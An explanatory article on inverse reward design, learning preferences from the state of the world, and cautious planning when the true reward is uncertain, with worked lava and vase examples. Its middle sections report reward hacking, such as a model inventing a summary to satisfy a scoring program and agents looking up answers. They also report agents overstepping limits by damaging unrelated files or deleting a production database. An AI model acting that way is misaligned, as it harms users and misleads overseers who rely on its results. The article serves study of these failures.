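# Inferring unstated preferences from reward functions and from the state of the environment

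## Why does a stated goal leave so much unsaid?

People who give a machine a goal state only part of what they want. In artificial intelligence, the goal is often a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and the machine tries to maximize the total. Writing a reward function that covers everything its designer cares about has proved very hard, and since the late 2010s researchers have tried to infer the missing part from evidence that people provide unintentionally. Inverse reward design (2017) treats the written reward function as a clue to what its designer wanted. Learning from the initial state (2019) treats a place where people have lived, with its intact crockery and clean floors, as a record of what they cared about.

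In the standard example, from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks her household robot to go to the purple door, and there is a vase on the shortest path. The reward function rewards the robot for being at the door and has no term for vases. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward, while walking round it takes time, so a robot that is working correctly goes straight through. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, stress that the robot can predict that its route will break the vase. It has no way to tell that this is a bad result.

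### States, features and weights

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as taking one step to the left. The usual mathematical model for these problems is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the robot has). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state and moment, or gives odds for each action if the robot sometimes randomises. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

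A *feature* is a measurable property of a state. In Alice's room the features are the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and whether it is at each of the doors. Most of the rewards in this research are *linear*, meaning that they are weighted sums of features:

r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, and the *weights* w are numbers that set how much each feature counts for or against that state.

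A made-up example shows the effect of a missing weight. Suppose the robot has ten steps. The direct route breaks the vase at step 2 and reaches the door at step 4, while the detour reaches the door at step 6. If the reward function has only a weight of 1 on being at the door, the direct route earns 7, one for each step from the fourth to the tenth, and the detour earns 5. Now suppose Alice's real weight on broken vases is −1, applied at each of the nine steps from the second to the tenth. The detour still earns 5, but the direct route earns 7 − 9 = −2. Any penalty above 2/9 per step would have made the robot take the detour.

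The reward function Alice wrote down is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* would express what she wants, including what she never mentioned. The two agree about the door but differ on the weight given to vases, which Alice never considered. In a linear reward, leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the robot behaves as if Alice had said she was indifferent to vases, even though she meant nothing by the omission. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems for the field, also uses a vase to show that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others.

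### Side effects and reward hacking

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways an incomplete reward can fail. A *side effect* is a change that the machine causes and that its stated goal neither includes nor rules out. One of the paper's examples is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family. In *reward hacking*, the machine collects the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to stand for, like a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to suck it up again. The broken vase is a side effect, since the robot does reach the door. If Alice had rewarded the robot for a camera image full of purple, parking in front of a purple curtain would be reward hacking.

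One documented example of a side effect comes from a fusion experiment published in 2022, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour. Researchers working with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network by trial and error to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible, but it used coils meant for a different purpose in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared something would break. Any engineer would have known to avoid that strain, which is presumably why nobody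 had thought to rule it out. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version worked without straining the machine.

Side effects are now more likely to appear in software projects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write code, records agents changing unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management cases and leaving behind unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks. These are the worst figures, not averages, but the usual scoring misses all such behavior because it checks only whether the task got done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging people's files and found that 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. People mostly file reports when something has gone wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often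 such harm happens. Where it was possible to tell what the user knew, 8 percent of users never found out about the damage.

A *tacit constraint* is a limit that a person holds but has not stated. Some accidents of this sort fall outside that definition. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from the agent's confession, which suggests that somebody had stated the relevant limits and the agent broke them anyway. If so, better inference about unstated wishes might not have prevented the deletion.

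*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) describes a clear case of reward hacking. The researchers gave language models a set of small tasks, each described in its own text file, and told them that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. One file, which should have held an article to summarise, was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, opened the empty file, read the scoring program, and then made up a summary in the format that would earn the points. Every leading model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the model that had been through extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) to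 improve its reasoning gamed the task more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. Later models do this too. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui reported that nearly every coding model he tested looked for the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. In a well-known 2016 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, an agent playing the boat race CoastRunners never finished the course. It circled a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared, scoring about 20 percent above the human average. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, saw something similar when they put language models into a much simpler, text-based boat race, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between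 two squares. But this looks more like bad play than hacking, because the loop earned only 9.43 points of the reward that the game gives, while a Qwen model that went round the track properly earned 24.07. Their tomato-watering task is a clearer example of hacking, since GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 there on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one that measures what the designers wanted.

Better information about people's wishes may not be enough to cure both failures. The CoastRunners agent had no notion of what a race is for, and in the tokamak the information was missing. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, describes models that could often say that users would not want what they were doing, and did it anyway.

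### What a description leaves out

The trouble with unstated limits resembles an older problem in logic, the *frame problem*. A description of what an action changes also has to cover everything the action leaves alone. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this in 1969, when they were trying to express the effects of actions in formulas so that a machine could reason about its plans. In one of their examples, a person looks up another person's number in the telephone book and dials it. They could not prove that the two would end up in conversation until they added a separate assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

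The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. A red object is in a house, and there are two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. If the object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, statements such as "moving an object does not change its colour". With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements. Fifty actions and two hundred properties would need nearly ten thousand, all too obvious for anyone to want to write down.

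Logicians eventually dealt with this problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formalizing this "common sense law of inertia" took years, because in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Shah and colleagues draw the parallel with rewards. A reward function is likely to specify what to do and omit what they call the frame properties, the things that should stay as they are. The parallel is good, but assuming inertia is harder to justify for rewards than for predictions. It is a decent default for predictions because most actions leave most things alone. The robot in Alice's room correctly predicts what will happen to the vase, but it has no indication of which predicted changes matter to Alice. Assuming she wants nothing changed is an unreliable default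 for a robot whose job is to change things.

The list of things not to do is also much longer than the task. In a living room with two hundred objects, each of which could break or end up in the wrong place, there are four hundred possible changes, and "go to the purple door" covers none of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, makes the same point about a robot that has to carry a box across a room: people expect it to spare the vase, but also the furniture and anyone standing there. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served and has an incentive to be quick. It might track dirt and oil over the furniture, since it has a reason to hurry and none to clean up. It might knock over the wine cabinet, or keep serving when the electricity fails. It might also split each dish into several smaller ones to collect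 more points, which is reward hacking, while the other failures are side effects or close to it. They describe their list as incomplete.

Every item on such a list is obvious once somebody has said it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concedes that a penalty for breaking a vase is easy to add if the designer thinks of the vase in advance, but the difficulty is thinking of it. Shah and Krasheninnikov have a plausible explanation for why people don't. People request a chore because they want something in the house to change, so the request is about that change. Nobody asks for the vase to be in one piece, because it already is. The more fully the world already satisfies a preference, the more likely people are to forget it when they write a reward function.

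### Working back from choices to wants

A machine might still infer these preferences even if people cannot list them. The basic tool is Bayes' rule, the right way to revise a belief given new evidence. It multiplies the *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that Alice does or doesn't care about clean floors, and then sees her wipe her shoes at the door. If people who care do this nine times in ten and people who don't care do it three times in ten, the probability that she cares rises from 50 to 75 percent. In reward inference, the hypotheses are different settings of the weights w.

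*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies this kind of reasoning to behaviour. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. A robot that watches Alice walk round the vase every morning has some evidence that she wants it whole. If her detour crosses the carpet along the wall, the robot also has evidence that she likes the carpet. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all paths equally good. Demonstrations narrow down the possible reward functions but leave more than one, so the prior still matters.

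IRL also needs a model of how people act on what they want, including the mistakes they make. It usually assumes that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfection as β grows. With β = 1 and two options whose values differ by one unit, the person takes the better one about 73 percent of the time. If the values differ by five units, the figure is more than 99 percent, so mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. Shah and colleagues use a version for sequences of steps, in which the value of an action includes the reward the person can expect afterwards.

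These methods can use evidence other than demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that writing a reward function is also a purposeful act, so a machine can treat the function as evidence of what the writer wanted instead of as the definition of it. That evidence is limited to the situations the writer had in mind. If Alice chose her weights for an empty corridor, the missing weight on vases is no evidence of whether she cares about them, and a robot that knows which *training environment* she had in mind can take that into account. The other source of evidence is what people have left in place. Alice has been walking around the room for months by the time the robot is switched on, so the intact vase suggests that she has been avoiding it.

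## How can a written reward be read as evidence?

To treat a reward function as evidence, a robot needs a model of how the designer chose it. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) assumes that the designer pictured a particular environment and picked a reward function that would make the robot behave well there. The robot can then infer from the function what the designer probably wanted and which weights the designer had no reason to get right.

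The running example in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is an outdoor robot. Its designer expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, and she wants it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, so she leaves it out of the reward function, just as Alice left out the vase.

### The designer's problem

IRD inverts an existing problem, which comes from research on animal motivation. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what reward function evolution ought to build into a creature. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2010 version with the same title.) Their answer separates reward, which the creature pursues, from *fitness*, which measures how well its life goes by evolution's standard. The optimal reward function is the one whose pursuit leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments the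 creature might be born into. In symbols, following Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

best r = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of a creature that learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories.

The best reward often differs from fitness. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the creature couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many produced higher fitness than rewarding fitness alone. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was small,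 about 0.04 per step. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the creature well watered but lowered its fitness.

In that experiment the proxy differs from the real objective because the creature is a limited learner and needs the help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the designer's mistakes. Their version of the *reward design problem* has four parts: the true reward, the training environment, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and an *agent model*, which is her idea of how the robot would behave under each proxy. Her task is to choose the proxy that would lead the robot to earn the most true reward in the training environment.

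### Inverting it

In IRD, the robot knows the proxy reward but not the true reward. It also knows the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and the agent model. It has a set of candidate true rewards, with a prior probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, points out that these candidates need not match the available proxies. A designer may want something she cannot express in the notation she works with.

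The link between the two is an assumption about the designer: the more true reward a proxy's behaviour earns in the training environment, the more likely she is to choose that proxy. For candidate true weights w, this becomes

P(proxy | w, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, except that the designer chooses among reward functions instead of actions, so β now measures the designer's skill at choosing a proxy.

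Linear rewards make the calculation easier. Let f̃ stand for the feature totals that the robot should expect to run up in the training environment if it follows the proxy, such as the number of steps on dirt and the number on grass. The expected true reward is then w·f̃, which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f̃) / Z(w)

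Z(w) is a *normalising constant*, the sum of exp(β w·f) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where f is the feature totals each proxy would produce. Dividing by Z(w) turns the exponential into a probability, because this compares the behaviour the designer got with all the behaviour she could have got.

The weights the designer wrote enter this formula only through f̃, so the robot no longer needs them once it has worked out how the proxy would make it behave in training.

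### Dirt, grass and lava

Suppose, for example, that the training environment has only two routes to the target, one with four steps on dirt and the other with two steps on grass. The designer chooses between two proxies, one producing each route, and picks the one that produces the dirt route. The robot considers three candidates for the true weights, gives them equal priors, and sets β = 1.

| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True reward, dirt route | True reward, grass route | Probability of choosing the dirt proxy | Posterior |
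|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −3, 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| B | −1, −3, −5 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| C | −1, −1, 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

If A is true, the designer picks the dirt proxy with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or about 0.881. The same formula with C's numbers gives 0.119. The three probabilities add up to about 1.881, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors.

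Candidate C's share falls from one third to about 6 percent, because a designer who minded grass no more than dirt would have wanted the shorter route. The shares of candidates A and B rise equally, because the two differ only in the weight on lava and neither route crosses lava. C's share is below 1 percent with β = 2 and about 16 percent with β = 0.5, but no value of β separates A from B.

Now suppose the designer's proxy had exactly the same weights as candidate A, including a zero for lava. The posteriors would not change. A designer who hates lava would have been just as happy with that proxy, since it gave her everything she wanted in the only environment she had in mind.

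The result changes if the training environment also contains lava. There could be a third route, a single step across lava, and a third proxy that produces it. If the designer still picks the dirt proxy, B's posterior rises to about 0.95, while A and C get less than 0.03 each. Under A or C the lava route would have carried no penalty, and she would almost certainly have chosen it. The dirt proxy still assigns zero to lava, but her choice of it is now strong evidence that she hates lava, because she passed up the chance to send the robot across it.

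IRD therefore needs a record of the environments that the designer anticipated. In return, the designer has to get the incentives right for only one decision problem instead of for every situation the robot might face, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

The tie between A and B reflects a lack of evidence, and a candidate with a weight of +5 on lava would tie with them too. Only the prior can separate such candidates, so a robot that starts out thinking B nine times as likely as A will still think so afterwards. One reviewer of the paper that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted to NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked what to do about the prior and conceded that there would be no universal answer. The candidates also have to include something close to the truth. If the robot described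 terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants, and inference over such sums wouldn't help. How the robot should act while a tie lasts is a question about planning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan cautiously in their experiments, which are set in a toy world called Lavaland.

Ignoring the written numbers has an odd result, though. A designer whose true weights were a fourth candidate, (−1, −300, 0), would choose the dirt proxy almost every time, compared with 88 percent of the time for A. Starting from equal priors, the robot therefore assigns slightly more probability to a grass weight of −300 than to −3, even if the designer wrote −3. Most people would take a written −3 to mean roughly −3. That seems the better reading for terrain the designer had considered, but IRD can recover it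 only through the prior or through a richer training environment, in which some stretches of grass are worth crossing and the proxy makes the robot cross them. The case for ignoring the numbers is much stronger for lava, which the designer hadn't considered.

The example also simplifies the agent model by assuming that each proxy always produces its route. In the paper, the designer expects the robot to be Boltzmann-rational too, so it sometimes takes the worse route. If the two proxies are the weights of A and of C, this change moves the posteriors to about 0.451, 0.451 and 0.098. Her choice of proxy is slightly less informative because it no longer fully determines which route the robot takes.

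### The hard part of the calculation

All three candidates in the table give the dirt route the same true reward, −4. If the robot scored them by exp(β w·f̃) alone, without Z(w), each would keep its prior probability of one third. Everything the robot learned about grass therefore came from comparing the dirt route with the alternative through Z(w).

Z(w) also makes IRD computationally demanding. Bayes' rule always involves a normalising constant, the sum over all hypotheses, but standard sampling methods never need to compute it because it is the same for every hypothesis. Z(w) is an additional sum, over the proxies rather than the candidate true rewards. It is different for each candidate, so it doesn't cancel. Statisticians call such problems *doubly intractable*. Each term in Z(w) depends on how the robot would behave under one proxy, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find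 that out. This is trivial with two proxies and two routes, but when the weights can take any value there are infinitely many proxies, each with its own planning problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One is to draw a random sample of N proxies, solve the planning problem for each, and use the sample in place of the whole set:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·f_w) + Σ exp(β w·f_i)

The sum runs over the sampled proxies, and f_i gives the feature totals for proxy i. The robot computes these totals once and reuses them for every candidate. The extra term at the front treats the candidate w as if it were one of the proxies, with f_w as the feature totals for a robot that maximises w. Each new candidate therefore requires the robot to solve only one new planning problem.

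Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the extra term helped in practice. The likely reason, given in a footnote to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, is that the largest term in a sum of exponentials accounts for most of the total, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that maximises w. The lava example illustrates this. Suppose the sample contains only one proxy, the one that produces the dirt route. Without the extra term, the robot has nothing to compare that route with, so all three candidates stay at one third. With it, the robot takes into account that a designer with C's weights could have had the grass route, and the posteriors become about 0.447, 0.447 and 0.107, which is already fairly close to the exact answer.

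One version of the paper misprints the first term as w·f_w, omitting the exponential and β. Another version and the dissertation have the full term. With the misprinted term, the probability can be negative. For candidate A, w·f_w is −4 and the exponentials in the rest of the sum come to about 0.02 if the sample has one proxy for each route, so the total, and therefore the probability, would be negative.

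The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over everything the robot could do in the training environment:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·f(route)))^β, summed over all possible routes

This turns the IRD posterior into one that existing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods can compute. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment and records the resulting feature totals. It then runs IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations with those totals. With β = 5, the proxy counts as five demonstrations. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be better at writing rewards.

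In the lava example with β = 1, this shortcut gives exactly the right answer, because there is one proxy for each route and the two sums are identical. The sums differ when some behaviour is much easier to specify than the rest. Suppose the designer has ten proxies to choose from and nine of them produce the dirt route. Exact IRD then gives posteriors of about 0.391, 0.391 and 0.218. Candidate C remains quite plausible, because a somewhat careless designer would probably have ended up with the dirt route whatever she wanted. The shortcut takes less computation, but it still gives C only 0.063 because it counts routes and ignores how many proxies lead to each.

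Neither posterior depends on anything that is the same for all the options. If ten steps of dirt led up to the fork where the two routes part, every total would change but the posteriors would not. Without a normalising constant, those ten steps would count against any candidate that penalises dirt, even though the designer could not have avoided them.

Hadfield-Menell argues in the dissertation that a designer has reason to write a reward, even if the robot will treat it as a set of demonstrations, because people often can't demonstrate the behaviour themselves. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly, so in practice people specify something more abstract, such as a series of points for the hand to pass through, and leave the motors to a controller. A demonstration can also be so clumsy that no set of weights would make it the best choice. A robot that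 looks for the best action under its inferred weights will then never copy it. A written reward avoids this difficulty because some behaviour always maximises it.

### Saying less than one means

People interpret each other's sentences in much the same way. *Pragmatics* is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Much of it builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained this extra meaning by what listeners can expect of a cooperative speaker. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true even if all of them are, but a listener concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as pragmatic interpretation applied to rewards.

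The Bayesian version of this idea is the *Rational Speech Acts* framework. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an example about cookies. The framework starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only the dictionary meanings of words. A speaker chooses her words for this listener, usually to leave him with as little doubt as possible. A pragmatic listener then asks which state of affairs would have led such a speaker to choose those words.

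Suppose Alice ate at least one of three cookies and can say only "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives each number a probability of 1/3, while one who hears "all" is certain she ate three. With β = 1, an Alice who ate all three says "some" only a quarter of the time. An Alice who ate one or two has to say "some", because "all" would be false. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives three cookies a probability of 1/9, and one and two cookies 4/9 each. As in the lava table, the hypothesis under which the speaker would have preferred something else loses most of its probability, and two others stay equal because her choice was equally likely under both.

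The designer corresponds to the speaker, the proxy to the utterance, and the other proxies to the other things she could have said. A robot that maximises the proxy as written corresponds to a literal listener, and IRD to a pragmatic one. The training environment is the context of the conversation. The parallel also explains the example of the ten proxies above. If nine of the ten things a speaker could say have the same effect, her choice of one of those nine gives little evidence of what she means.

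The comparison fails, however, because Alice wants to be informative and the reward designer has a different goal. If the lava designer wanted to inform the robot about her values, and could write any weights she liked, then her zero on lava would be a strong sign that she doesn't mind lava, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. IRD avoids this conclusion because it assumes she is trying to get good behaviour in one environment, where mentioning lava would make no difference. A robot that assumed she was trying to be informative, as listeners usually do in conversation, would treat every oversight as a deliberate statement, which is the problem IRD was meant to solve.

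*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker of the second kind. She advises a mushroom picker and chooses her words to improve his picks, whether or not his beliefs end up accurate. Each patch contains three of nine kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches. She can give an instruction ("take that one") or describe the value of a single feature ("blue is −2"). Her *horizon*, H, is the number of choices she expects him to make. She gives the patch in front of her a weight of 1/H and gives the rest to future patches, which she can't see.

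In simulations, speakers with short horizons, who planned for only one or two of the listener's choices, mostly gave instructions or exaggerated. Such a speaker may overstate the value of spots, or praise worthless ones, to get the listener to take the right mushroom from the current patch. A proxy reward that works in training but fails elsewhere is the same sort of statement. When the horizon was longer than two choices, speakers who could use descriptions used only descriptions, and what they said was more useful in other patches. If the listener knows the speaker's horizon, inferring the speaker's preferences is equivalent to inverse reward design (IRD). This inference helped most when the horizon was short, which is when the literal meaning was least reliable.

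In conversation the listener usually doesn't know the speaker's horizon. When the simulated speaker considered only the patch in front of her but the listener assumed she was looking further ahead, he generalised too far and did worse than if he had taken her literally. In IRD terms, he believed that the designer had considered more environments than she had. Sumers and colleagues then had the listener infer the horizon along with the reward, which made his conclusions more cautious but removed most of that risk. IRD as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it doesn't infer which environments the designer considered, because the robot receives the training environment. In an online experiment for their other paper, Sumers and colleagues found that the speaker model predicted what real people said and that the pragmatic listener could recover the rewards they had in mind.

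Words can also refer to things that aren't there, so someone can usefully warn a forager about a poisonous mushroom that neither of them has come across. But IRD can't learn anything from a lava penalty if the training environment has no lava, because the penalty doesn't affect behaviour there. That is hard to accept, because a designer who writes −5 for lava presumably means it. The assumption that keeps the robot from reading too much into an omission also makes it ignore an explicit warning, unless the warning is supplied as separate evidence.

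This matters for systems that are given goals in ordinary language. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy reward and the intention behind it as the true one. The gap between them consists of requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they had already rejected without recording why. To apply IRD to a prompt, a machine would need to know what else the user might have typed and which situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can specify both as part of the problem, but a coding agent given a one-line request has to guess them.

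## What should a machine do when it is unsure of the reward?

After inference, the robot has a probability for each candidate reward, but it still needs a way to choose what to do. In the lava example, it gives candidates A and B 47 percent each and C 6 percent, and it can't tell whether its designer minds lava. Suppose it has to choose between a short route, with one dirt step and one lava cell, and a detour of four dirt steps.

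| Route | Reward under A | Reward under B | Reward under C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dirt step, one lava cell | −1 | −6 | −1 | −3.34 | −6 |
| Four dirt steps | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

If the robot takes the route with the best average reward, it crosses the lava. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, averaging discards the uncertainty the robot has computed. Planning for the average is the same as planning with one reward function whose weights are the averages of the candidates' weights. The average weight on lava is −2.34, so the robot treats a lava cell as slightly worse than two steps of dirt. None of the candidates has that weight, because the designer either doesn't mind lava at all or minds it a lot.

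The problem gets worse if the robot also considers a candidate D that matches A except that it gives lava a weight of +5. D fits the proxy as well as A and B do, so the +5 cancels the −5. Lava's average weight is then zero, which makes it more attractive than dirt.

*Risk-averse planning* means choosing a plan that does acceptably even under unfavourable hypotheses about the true reward. In the simplest version, the robot chooses the plan with the best worst case. The lava route could be as bad as −6 and the detour is never worse than −4, so the robot takes the detour.

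### Worst case per route or per step

When there are infinitely many candidates, the robot can't check them all, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of weights from the posterior and plan against the worst weights in the sample. A larger sample tends to make the robot more cautious because it is more likely to include improbable candidates. A candidate with a posterior probability of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 500.

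The robot can look for the worst case in two ways. It can score each route by the single set of sampled weights that is worst for the route as a whole:

score of a route = the minimum over the sampled w of w·f(route)

Or it can find the worst weights separately at every step and add up the results:

score of a route = Σ (the minimum over the sampled w of w·f(s)), summed over the states s on the route

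Suppose the training environment had neither lava nor ice, and a new route crosses one cell of each. One set of sampled weights gives −5 for lava and 0 for ice, and another gives the reverse. Ignoring other steps, the route's worst-case score is −5 if the same set of weights applies to every step, and −10 if the set can change from step to step.

A score of −10 can be reasonable even though neither set of weights penalises both lava and ice, because a designer who hates both would fit the proxy just as well, and the sample may have missed her. If there are ten unfamiliar terrains and the designer has an independent 50% chance of hating each, only about one candidate in a thousand hates them all. The step-by-step method works without sampling that candidate, as long as each terrain has a bad weight in at least one sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is why the method was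 much more robust in their trials. It is also easier to compute, because giving each state its own worst-case reward produces an ordinary reward function that any standard planner can maximise, whereas the worst case for a whole route generally can't be split up by state.

### The reference point

Moving the zero point of a feature can change what a robot does when it plans for the worst case, even though that zero point is usually arbitrary. Averaging over the possible rewards avoids this problem.

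If the robot measures every route's features relative to the lava route, the lava route now scores 0 under every candidate. The detour has three more dirt steps and one fewer lava cell, so it scores −3 under A and C and +2 under B. Its worst case of −3 is below 0, so the robot crosses the lava. The posterior hasn't changed, and the averages still differ by 0.66 in favour of the lava route. In a choice between two routes, the one used as the zero point wins unless the other is better under every candidate.

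Hadfield-Menell attributes the problem to approximate inference. Adding a constant to all the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged, so the sampled weights are comparable in the preferences they imply but not in their absolute totals. He expects the differences in totals to cancel out if the inference is perfect. That seems too optimistic, because the choice still flips in the lava example, where the posterior is exact.

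The remedy is to give each sampled set of weights w its own reference value c, and to choose the route that maximises the worst case of w·f(route) − c. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting c.

The simplest reference point is the starting state. If its reward is set to zero under all the weights, a robot that has very little idea what its designer wants will try to stay where it is.

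Another option is the reward the robot would have collected by following the proxy in the training environment, w·f̃. The robot then falls back on behavior like what the designer saw, or could have seen, in training. In the lava example, the training route was four steps of dirt, the same as the detour, so the detour scores 0. The lava route has a worst case of −2, so the robot takes the detour.

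The last is the logarithm of Σ exp(w·f(route)), summed over all the available routes. Subtracting it turns each score into the log-probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with those weights would take the route. This sends the robot across the lava, even though judging each route against the alternatives sounds reasonable. The detour has the worse worst case because someone with A's weights would take it only 5 percent of the time, while someone with B's weights would cross the lava about 12 percent of the time.

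Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared all six combinations of the two ways of taking the minimum and the three reference values. Planning per step made the biggest difference, and the training reference did best. They think it did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a familiar kind of route was usually available. In a building where everything is new, no route would match the training behavior, and a different reference might work better.

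### Lavaland

In the main experiment, a robot crosses simulated grids of dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. The true reward favours arriving quickly and avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and cautious planning. The IRD robots approximated the posterior using either sampled proxies or the inverse reinforcement learning shortcut.

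In the side-effect condition, the robot has a feature that detects lava. As in the worked example, the IRD robot can't rule out a large penalty on that feature, so it plans around the lava.

The reward-hacking condition gives the robot two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The two sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy uses only the first sensor may head for the lava, especially if it is closer than the real target. The IRD robot considers a reward based on the other sensor as likely to be the true reward as the proxy, so it goes to a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

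Real robots rarely have a detector for something their designers forgot. In the harder conditions, the robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, with no separate indicator for lava. The intended proxy reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the simulated designer uses 1,000 example observations to fit a linear formula that predicts these rewards from the 50 numbers. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns the rewards to those labels.

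The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions, and results with the linear formula were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the rates as a bar chart without the exact numbers. The chart's scale stops at 40 percent for the two simple conditions and at 80 percent for the harder ones, so even the literal robot avoided lava in most of the simple runs.

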